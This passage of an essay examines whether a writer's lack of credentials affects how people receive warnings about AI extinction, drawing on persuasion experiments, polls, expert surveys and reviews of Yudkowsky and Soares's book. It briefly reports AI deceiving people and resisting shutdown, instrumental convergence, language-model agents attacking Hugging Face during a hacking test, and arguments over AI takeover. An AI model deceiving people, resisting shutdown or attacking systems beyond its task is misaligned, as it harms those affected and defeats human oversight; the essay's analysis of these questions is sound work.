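| Chance that the source is reliable | Belief after weak evidence | Belief after conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 80% |
| 90% | 59% | 95% |

The source makes a difference of 3 percentage points with weak evidence and 15 with conclusive evidence. No single report from the less reliable source can raise this listener's confidence above 80%, however impressive the evidence sounds. This limit applies only to evidence she takes on trust. If she can check the evidence herself, she doesn't have to rely on the source to report it accurately, so a writer without credentials has more to gain than a professor from showing readers where to check.

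Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason roughly like this. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues, including one about whether a drug was safe. The speaker said that either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects, and that he had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced his listener should be. Both the amount of evidence and the source affected the ratings, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* were rated even more convincing than the two separate effects would have predicted.

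The second experiment measured changes in people's own beliefs. The researchers asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates whether an energy drink would give them more energy, before and after they read a message from a consumer watchdog or a spam email. When the evidence was moderately weak, mostly athletes' endorsements, the watchdog's message changed beliefs more than the spam email did. When the evidence was strong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

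With only 20 students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this result offers self-taught writers only limited encouragement. The strong message also mentioned Japanese laboratories and "independent scientific tests", so students who believed it may have been trusting those scientists rather than the spammer. Yudkowsky can draw on other scientists' authority in the same way when he cites published experiments, but less easily when he relies on his own reasoning.

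In the first experiment, the source mattered most when the evidence was strong, and in the second, when the evidence was of middling quality. Hahn and colleagues argue that probability theory allows both patterns, because beliefs have less room to move near the ends of the scale. They may be right, but a theory that allows either pattern is hard to refute without exact numerical predictions. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) later compared numerical ratings with a model's predictions and found a broad match.

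In *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, Madsen and Wong (2023) tested the two models against each other. They asked 260 people to judge how likely a fictional woman was to follow a man's advice about buying headphones or hiking shoes, choosing an investment, or betting on a horse. Some participants read about women who knew and cared a lot about the decision, and others read about women who knew and cared little. Compared with an assumed starting estimate of 50%, participants' estimates averaged 26 percentage points higher when the man was reliable and 17 points lower when he was unreliable. They averaged 11 points higher when his arguments were strong and 1 point lower when they were weak.

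The source and the argument both mattered whether or not the woman cared, contrary to what Petty and colleagues would have predicted. Madsen and Wong also list earlier studies that failed to reproduce the older pattern, including one on how advertising affects children and young adolescents. But their own participants had nothing at stake and were guessing how someone else would react, so their answers may reflect popular theories of persuasion more than persuasion itself. The unreliable man also had both poor expertise and deceptive intentions, so the large effect of the source can't be put down to expertise alone. This matters for Yudkowsky, whose critics more often accuse him of being wrong than of lying.

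### The price of an unlikely claim

A speaker's reputation affects how people receive his claim, and the claim can also affect his reputation. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) studied both effects with short texts. In one example, Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough.

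Among 99 people, mostly recruited through Lund University in Sweden, reliable speakers raised belief in a claim by about 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Unreliable speakers, such as Michael the addict, lowered it by about 0.7, so people treated their word as evidence for the opposite. When the researchers repeated the test with 79 online workers, reliable speakers raised belief by 2.2 points and unreliable ones lowered it by 1.7. If a layperson puts a self-taught writer in the unreliable category, his endorsement could make them believe a claim less. But a drug addict giving medical advice is an extreme case, and many people would presumably regard a writer without a degree as merely unproven.

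A separate group of 131 people rated the speakers before and after hearing their claims. Expected claims raised a speaker's perceived reliability by about 0.5 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by about 1.1. When the researchers repeated this with another 79 online workers, the rise was about the same, but the estimated fall was only 0.2 points and could have been zero, so the fall is less certain than the rise.

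Such a penalty can be rational. In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source tells the truth, while an unreliable one asserts a claim half the time, whether or not it is true. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and thinks a writer is 60% likely to be reliable. The chance that he is reliable and asserts the claim is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The chance that he is unreliable and asserts it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Once he has asserted it, the probability that he is reliable falls to 0.06 / 0.26, or 23%, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 31%. If a professor she thinks is 90% likely to be reliable says the same thing, the probability that he is reliable falls to 64%, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 68%.

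In this example, both speakers lose credibility by saying something unlikely, but the professor keeps far more of it. This makes it harder to blame Yudkowsky's reputation on his lack of credentials, because people who think extinction by AI is very unlikely have a reason to trust him less once he predicts it, whatever his schooling.

### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

Yudkowsky also expresses confidence in his views, saying that extinction is nearly certain. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) examined how an adviser's confidence affects his credibility. In the first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders and could win prizes for accuracy. An invented adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then suggested a ten-pound range and said how sure he was. Confident advisers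 were 85% to 100% sure, and unconfident ones 25% to 35%. Each adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five, and participants learned the true weight after each one. They later rated his credibility from 1 to 5.

| Adviser's first five answers | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| All wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped advisers who were right and hurt those who were wrong. But it had no significant effect on how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice. That movement depended mainly on the adviser's accuracy.

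A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. When they could find out for free, they again gave the lowest rating to the confident adviser who kept being wrong. When they couldn't find out, they rated confident advisers higher than unconfident ones, 3.54 against 3.20. They also moved an average of 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer, compared with 60% for an unconfident one's.

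Other participants could buy the information by giving up one of their tickets in a prize lottery. They bought it less often when the adviser was confident, an average of 0.63 times in five chances compared with 1.58. Confidence therefore made people less likely to check the advice as well as more likely to follow it.

Nobody can yet check a prediction that AI will kill everyone, so someone who makes it confidently is like the adviser whose accuracy was unknown, and his confidence may help him persuade readers. Yudkowsky's old forecasts can be checked, but this takes hours of reading archived web pages and mailing lists. Ben Garfinkel's review of those forecasts spared its readers much of that work. On this evidence, readers who know about the failed nanotechnology prediction should judge Yudkowsky more harshly than if he had made it tentatively, while those who don't know about it may be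 impressed by his certainty.

The comparison is limited because Sah and colleagues gave every adviser the same advantage, a better photograph, and so did not test whether confidence works differently for people with and without credentials. Their advisers also only stated a percentage, without boasting or insulting anyone, which models an overconfident forecast well but not an arrogant manner.

### Scientists who admit what they don't know

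Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing manner in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*. They ran five studies, with 2,034 people in total, on intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs may be limited or wrong. In the first, a survey, people who thought scientists were humble also tended to trust them. But people who like scientists may simply think well of them in every respect, so the researchers then ran experiments.

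In one experiment, 317 people read an article about Susan Moore, an invented scientist studying treatments for long COVID. In one version, a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In another, the colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". A third version mentioned neither quality. Average trust was 6.43 for the humble scientist, 6.17 for the neutral description and 5.62 for the assertive one. The difference between the humble and neutral versions was not statistically significant, so the clearer result is that seeming arrogant lowered trust. People were also less inclined to believe the assertive scientist's research.

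The descriptions affected whether readers thought Moore was honest and well-meaning more than whether they thought she was competent. If this holds for writing about AI, people may doubt the motives of a writer who seems arrogant more than his knowledge, and showing more expertise wouldn't fix that.

A third study, with 369 people and an invented psychologist, found a larger effect. Trust was 6.46 for the humble version, 5.98 for the neutral one and 5.33 for the arrogant one. The benefit of humility did not depend on the psychologist's gender. In the fourth study, on climate science, the benefit did not depend on the scientist's race or ethnicity, and people who read about a humble scientist were also more likely to seek information about the recommendations.

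All these people were scientists, so Koetke and colleagues showed that arrogance can reduce trust even in people with credentials. This supports the view that Yudkowsky's manner alone could have earned him a reputation for arrogance. It doesn't establish whether the same manner would lose him more trust than it would lose a professor. Humility might also help him less than it helps a scientist, whose doctorate can still reassure readers when she admits to gaps in her knowledge. A self-taught writer who admits to gaps may confirm readers' doubts about his knowledge. The researchers cite earlier arguments that humility can be less useful, or even harmful, for people with little social power. They found no such difference by gender or race, but they did not compare people with and without qualifications.

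A writer can show this kind of humility and still be confident. He can say he is 95% sure and also explain what would change his mind, where he has been wrong before and which questions he can't answer. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that this would be safer than only asserting his view, because a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong loses the most trust.

### Confidence and expertise varied together

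To test whether sounding confident reduces trust more for people without credentials than for people with them, researchers have to vary both confidence and credentials in the same experiment. Ciccione, Lakhlifi and colleagues (2026) came nearest to doing so in *The impact of commentators’ expertise and opinion in health communication*. They told 1,984 French speakers about an invented medical advance, either a vaccine against colon cancer or an X-ray test for the risk of heart attack, and asked them to accept that it was safe and effective. Participants then read a comment on it from a journalist, a doctor or the community of doctors. The comment was against the product, neutral, in favour or strongly in favour. The comments against and strongly in favour were both highly assertive.

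People trusted doctors more than a journalist, and the community of doctors more than one doctor. They also trusted commentators more when they favoured the approved product, though strong enthusiasm earned about as much trust as moderate approval. The researchers found no significant interaction between expertise and opinion, so there was no clear sign that the journalist lost more trust than the doctors by being assertive, whether in attacking the product or in praising it too warmly.

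This is weak evidence against the idea that confidence hurts people more when they lack credentials. Commenting on medicine is an ordinary part of a journalist's job, so the result may not apply to a self-taught man who contradicts professors about the end of the world. The critical commentators also denied something that participants had agreed to treat as true, which probably made all of those commentators look wrong. Most participants who gave their gender were women, and the average age was about 29, so the sample did not represent the French public.

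Participants also saw commentators who opposed the product as less expert, even though they knew the commentators' professions. If the same happens with AI, people who believe most specialists are relaxed about the danger may see anyone who raises the alarm as less expert, even a professor.

Ciccione and colleagues asked participants how much a speaker's expertise and assertiveness should influence them in real life. The most common answer was "a lot" for expertise and "not at all" for assertiveness. These people seem to have followed credentials on principle, much as rationalists follow arguments. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by van Antwerpen and colleagues, which found that people who knew more about science were more sensitive to signs of expertise. The educated readers who are best able to follow self-taught writers' arguments may therefore be the most likely to doubt their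 credentials.

Yet the commentator's expertise had no significant effect on what participants thought of the medical product or whether they would use it, while the commentator's opinion had a small effect on both. Participants had already heard that the product was safe and effective, which left an expert little to add, and nobody has given the public a comparable assurance about AI. Still, the result shows that asking people whom they trust doesn't measure what changes their minds.

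## Surveys of whom the public trusts on AI risk

Americans say they would trust university AI researchers more than AI company executives for guidance on AI safety, and about one in five would trust nobody. But they also think less of AI scientists than of scientists in general, so a degree in the subject may both help and hurt a speaker. Pollsters have mostly asked about broad groups such as researchers and executives, so the evidence about self-taught writers is indirect.

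### Guidance on AI safety

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to prevent extreme risks from AI and other technologies, commissioned the poll. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists university AI researchers among the most trusted sources, along with international bodies, non-profit AI researchers and independent technology journalists. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% favoured AI researchers or international bodies, and that AI companies and their leaders scored much lower. The 69% combines three groups, so the share for university researchers alone must be smaller.

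Yudkowsky and Soares work for a non-profit research institute, so they could claim to belong to one of the trusted groups. But a respondent who chooses "AI researchers at non-profits" may be picturing someone with a doctorate, and we can't tell from her answer whether she would still trust a researcher who never went to high school.

Of people very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted none of the listed sources, compared with 20% of all adults. The figure was 35% among people who had never used AI and 29% among conservatives. A better-qualified messenger may do little to persuade people who distrust every source.

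Bryson Gillette also scored people on how well they knew what AI can already do. The lowest scorers, 15% of the sample, trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. Among the highest scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. This is limited evidence that knowledge leads to concern, because the pollsters partly built the link into the test. They counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Safety researchers stress both points, so anyone they had persuaded would tend to score higher.

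People also hear about AI mainly from sources other than the ones they say they trust. Their top sources were social media, traditional news and science communicators. A self-taught writer with a large online audience can therefore reach the public without a university post, though people may not give his advice much weight.

### Competent but less trustworthy

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared views of AI scientists with views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. Working with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, they surveyed national samples of US adults. They asked 1,538 people about climate science in November 2023, and 1,555 in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025 about AI and science in general. People rated each group on 13 items from 1 to 5.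 The table gives some of the averages. Higher numbers are always more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means that people think the scientists' work causes them.

| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
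| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Feeling superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |

Overall, people viewed AI scientists significantly more negatively than either of the other groups, and their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025. Walter and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to concern about unintended consequences, which they count as part of a broader factor called prudence. AI scientists received their lowest score on that item in both years. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025, in which 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences.

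But unintended consequences explain only part of the gap. In 2025 AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 0.52 points on that item, by 0.59 on trustworthiness, and by about half a point on both sharing people's values and benefiting them personally. The gap in competence was only 0.26, and AI scientists scored higher on competence than on any other quality.

A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder is competent, which people already tend to believe about AI scientists, but not that she shares their values or will be careful. It may also lead people to associate her with those building the technology, so it could reduce their trust in her in a way that a degree in another science would not.

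Being an AI scientist could plausibly make someone who warns about AI less trusted, but Walter and colleagues did not measure this. They asked about AI scientists in general, and people might trust a scientist who warns against her own field more than they trust her colleagues. They also did not ask about people without scientific training. The AI scientists' trustworthiness rating of 2.97 is just below the middle of the scale, and a self-taught writer might well have scored lower.

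AI scientists scored almost the same as scientists in general on feeling superior, so their poorer reputation doesn't seem to come from unusual arrogance.

These results are compatible with the Future of Life Institute's poll. University researchers can be the most popular choice on a list that includes company executives even if people trust AI scientists less than other scientists. The institute's pollsters also specified that the researchers worked at universities, whereas someone asked about "AI scientists" may think of a company laboratory.

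Eom and colleagues sorted people by how much authority they gave to science, including how far they thought scientists should take part in public decisions. Among those who gave it the most authority, 48% thought AI very risky for society, compared with 53% of those who gave it the least. The two groups differed more about benefits, with 37% of the first and 18% of the second expecting large ones. If scientists' warnings were the main source of public fear, one might expect the people who defer most to science to be the most afraid, but they were slightly less likely to think AI very risky.

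### Company leaders and public alarm in 2026

Later polls have focused on AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of US adults had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In an October opinion piece, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) likewise wrote that most voters did not trust these leaders to act in society's interests. In Britain, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more.

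Hardwig thought laypeople could reasonably refuse to defer to an expert with a stake in the answer, and many people seem to be doing this. That should help writers who don't sell AI, but people who distrust a company's chief executive may also distrust its critics.

The same Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The figure depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. Opinion may have changed in the eighteen months between the polls, and "could potentially threaten" is also easier to agree with than "could cause the end".

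The concern also doesn't show whom people believed. Quinnipiac's pollsters mention recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and such news can alarm people who have never heard of Yudkowsky. When the pollsters asked which danger was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares warn mainly about the second danger, so much of the public is alarmed for different reasons. On policy, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred that companies slow down, a compromise the two writers reject.

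Political loyalty may be starting to matter too. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. In Eom and colleagues' survey that October, 47% to 50% of each group of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI very risky for society. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. If the split is real, a messenger's politics could come to affect his credibility on AI, whatever his training, as happens with climate change.

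### Changing the message or the messenger

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. It used 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The survey varied the subject of the message but not the speaker.

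Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might give everything high marks. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They give the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an example of a message that may catch people's attention and then make them defensive. Their test did not examine these explanations, but it does suggest that it is hard to persuade people with warnings of extinction even when the speaker's qualifications are not in question. If so,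 self-taught writers would still meet some of the same resistance if they all had doctorates.

The ranking is relative, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. Participants judged which messages would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative, but the researchers did not check whether anyone did so. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can sharply lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, because of a line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real.

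The test also compared styles of message, which is the closest it came to the question of authority. On jobs and children, messages that described a risk worked better than appeals to consensus. This hints that people may respond more to a concrete danger than to hearing that others agree about it, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a particular expert.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. One was by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, and another was an older warning about technology by Bill Joy. The others were a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. The experts found Russell's text the most convincing, but the differences were not statistically significant, and none of the texts clearly changed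 their views.

Field suggests that readers preferred warnings backed by an expert to more alarming ones. But each author had written a different text, so readers may have preferred Russell's arguments. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the questions after the reading, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. AI experts also probably rely less on an author's name than the public does.

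### What an AI credential certifies

Field mainly wanted to find out what experts knew and believed about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. About two thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, with smaller numbers from industry and AI safety research.

One question was about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on this idea, because it means a machine could resist being switched off without hating people. Field writes in the summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term. The detailed results are less stark: 21% knew it well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little.

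| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |

The last two terms come from ordinary machine learning. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of these people do roughly that for a living, yet 43% hardly knew the name. People can evidently understand an idea without knowing its technical name. The same may be true of instrumental convergence, since 51% of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

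Field found that experts who knew less about safety concepts tended to be less worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so knowing the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% (only about four people) thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

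Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample included a few safety researchers, most from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the other respondents, so they may account for much of the correlation.

An AI researcher who has never considered why a machine might resist being switched off has not yet given a reason to think it wouldn't. A sceptic can also reply that astronomers don't need to know astrology's vocabulary to reject it, and that experts lose little by not studying the theory of AI catastrophe if it is wrong. But astronomers can point to specific reasons why astrology fails.

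The survey therefore supports a limited version of Ballantyne's warning about experts who leave their own field, namely that a layperson should ask whether a machine learning researcher has examined the arguments about extinction. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less about the harder machine learning concepts. A layperson would do best to look for someone who knows both subjects. Neither a computer science degree nor years of writing about AI risk can establish that alone.

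A layperson who defers to AI researchers as a group still has to find out what they think, and the answer depends on the question asked. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in June and July 2024, 71% of whom had doctorates. Asked for their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 5% hype. 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

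On these figures, deferring to credentials would mean worrying much less than Yudkowsky does. But a researcher could think that AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Field cites a larger survey of conference authors in which about 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly one in ten or higher. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. In Field's own sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstated them.

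Researchers' views may also have shifted since 2024. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Their reasons may have varied, but a layperson who relied on credentials would now have some grounds to support a slowdown without judging any arguments about extinction.

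## How reviewers and commentators responded to warnings with and without credentials

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rarely held the authors' lack of credentials against them. Most answered the argument, and most also disliked the book's tone or certainty. A year later, in September 2026, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic gave a similar warning. His critics mostly accepted that he was competent and asked which movement he belonged to. Published reactions are good evidence of what people were willing to print about the person giving a warning, but weaker evidence of why they reacted as they did, since a reviewer may be put off by a missing degree and not mention it.

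### The missing diploma

Of ten reviews of the book, four mention the authors' schooling, their degrees or the limits of their expertise, mostly in passing. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Lee Konstantinou wrote that Yudkowsky had "no degrees or official pedigree", but his point was that Yudkowsky had become surprisingly influential anyway. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* mentions in half a sentence that Yudkowsky dropped out of high school. Gareth Watkins (2025) wrote more about Yudkowsky's background in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, describing a boy who outsmarted his teachers, burned out at 11 and took great pains to let readers know how clever he was. But Watkins doubts that IQ tests measure anything except skill at IQ tests, and he was mocking Yudkowsky's opinion of himself, not objecting to his lack of credentials. None of the four reviews mentions Soares's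 degree or his years at Microsoft and Google, which they probably would have if the reviewers had been weighing credentials carefully.

Only James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, based an objection on expertise. He noted that the authors often admit to going outside their expertise but still make "huge, confident recommendations". He was referring to their proposal that nuclear powers closely monitor AI research and attack any country that pursues the forbidden kind. He thought this could easily start a nuclear war. His objection is Ballantyne's complaint about trespassing, and it would apply equally to a professor of computer science who proposed the same policy.

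Reputation mattered more at an earlier stage, when reviewers were deciding whether to take the book seriously. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* starts from the sensible premise that people who predict the end of the world are usually kooks. The reviewer made an exception for Yudkowsky, partly because the eminent AI researchers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio take his concerns seriously, and then judged the argument on its merits. Ball also thought most people who scream that the sky is falling "can safely be ignored", but made an exception for Yudkowsky because he had influenced the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. In both cases, other people's respect for Yudkowsky substituted for a degree. A self-taught writer without such admirers might not have been reviewed at all, and a collection of reviews can't show how many writers have been overlooked this way.

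One reviewer seems to have thought the authors had credentials. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, an excerpt from a Washington Post review, introduces Yudkowsky as a "philosopher and computer scientist" and calls him and his co-author "certainly experts in their field". The reviewer also compared the world of AI to "an arcane religion", mentioned the "quasi-mystical" side of Yudkowsky's online community, and thought the book often read like a letter from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". The reviewer didn't know that any credentials were missing, so their absence can hardly explain this reaction.

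### Where the argument fails, according to its critics

Seven of the ten reviewers gave the argument a substantial answer, although few of them are AI specialists. That is more than one would expect if people judged warnings only by who gives them. But the reviewers disagreed about which step is weak.

Understanding AI's reviewer accepted that progress towards superhuman AI could be fast, and that engineers can't reliably give such a system the goals they want, but doubted that intelligence would give it power. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill, who controlled the armies and the money, stayed in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can't predict an AI's behaviour because they "grow" it from data rather than design it piece by piece. The reviewer replied that living things and societies also grow, so even a superhuman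 machine would have trouble predicting them and would need slow experiments to find out what works. The reviewer added that people threatened by the best AI could ask the second-best one for advice.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats the same claim about power as the book's strongest. The reviewer compared people facing a superintelligence to a five-year-old whose parent can see through almost any plan the child makes. The book, the reviewer noted, uses old armies and wild animals as its comparisons. The reviewer objected to two assumptions that the book barely defends: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own, and that there is no sense in waiting for more warning signs. A newcomer who reads both reviews will find that one critic rejects the claim about power and the other thinks it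 is secure.

Reason's reviewer objected to the authors' definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer argued that if steering is part of the definition, every sufficiently intelligent system will shape the world, and the authors have assumed what they set out to prove. Google Maps, for example, predicts how long a drive will take but can't clear the traffic. This is a fair complaint about the definition, but the reviewer also wrote that language models "have no ability to act in the world" and that engineers design the parts of AI agents that set goals. Those claims look less reassuring after the summer of 2026. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) describes how OpenAI set a large number of language-model agents to do well on a hacking test with few restrictions, which led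 to a series of attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, so he had no reason to exaggerate what the agents did.

Konstantinou disputed the idea that almost any goal leads a machine to seek power. He wrote that wanting to cross the street doesn't make him want to conquer the city, even if conquering it would make crossing slightly easier. Danyl McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day*, argued that if technological progress tends to produce machines that harvest whole suns for energy, alien machines should have darkened the stars by now. He didn't find this reassuring enough to dismiss the book, and he ended by asking readers how many chances they wanted to take.

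Three reviewers questioned the book's assumption that AI will become superintelligent suddenly. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asked how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would win, and what will happen before anyone builds it. On the last question, he noted that the book predicts a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI able to kill everyone. If there is no such break, engineers can use each generation of systems to make the next one safer. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, traced the problem to a missing premise from Yudkowsky's older writing, that AI will pass very quickly from below human ability to far above it (a "fast takeoff"). She found only two sentences about this in the book's introduction and no defence of it. Without a fast takeoff, the book's claim that humanity will get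 only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence is hard to believe. The Argument's reviewer also thought the weakest part of the case was the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

Yudkowsky told Collier, in response to an earlier version of her review, that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. She disagreed, and she also criticized how the authors treat evidence, because they kept the same conclusion after replacing one of its main premises. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would build AIs by hand, and he predicted that the AIs would end up with alien values. Programmers now grow AIs from data, and the book gives this as the reason to expect alien values. Collier allows that the authors could say the danger comes from superintelligence itself, however people build it, but then their chapter on how companies grow today's systems is irrelevant.

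Goldman would want to know that these three critics are not fully independent of one another. Collier calls herself a rationalist, The Argument's reviewer has argued with Yudkowsky for years and likes him, and Kraus once worked at the Center for AI Policy. But people that close to the subject had more reason than most to be kind to the book. Collier applied the argument norm to it and judged it unfavourably. She wrote that she cared more about whether its arguments were sound than about whether it raised awareness, and she advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead.

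### Tone, certainty and religious language

The table sorts the ten reviews. The last column covers words such as "cult", "guru" and "acolyte" that reviewers applied to the authors or to people around them.

| Reviewer | Schooling or expertise | Answers the argument | Objects to tone or certainty | Religious language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konstantinou | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watkins | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
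| Ball | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, about a splinter group |
| Reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Collier | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Argument | No | Yes | Yes | Only in quoting others |
| Kraus | No | Yes | Yes | Only in quoting others |
| Transformer | No | Partly | Yes | In passing |
| McLauchlan | No | Yes | Slightly | In passing |
| Understanding AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Clear yes | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 |

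These ten reviews are a convenience sample, mostly from magazines and newsletters that cover politics or technology, and another reader might sort some of them differently. They may also be more favorable than average. The sample leaves out the New York Times, whose reviewer wrote that the book "reads like a Scientology manual". Book Marks' page of review extracts for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes that line and another critic's verdict that the book is "simultaneously condescending and shallow".

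Sympathetic reviewers as well as opponents complained about the tone. Transformer's reviewer, who wanted the warning to succeed, called the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied" and feared that its fantasy-novel flourishes made the authors seem less competent. The Argument's reviewer found the parables at the start of each chapter exasperating, and Collier thought the authors visibly resented having to defend a point that seemed obvious to them. These critics know the authors' work well and take the danger seriously, so they were probably not objecting to Yudkowsky's schooling. Taste explains some of the disagreement, since the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the same writing "superb" and wanted everyone who cares about the future to read it.

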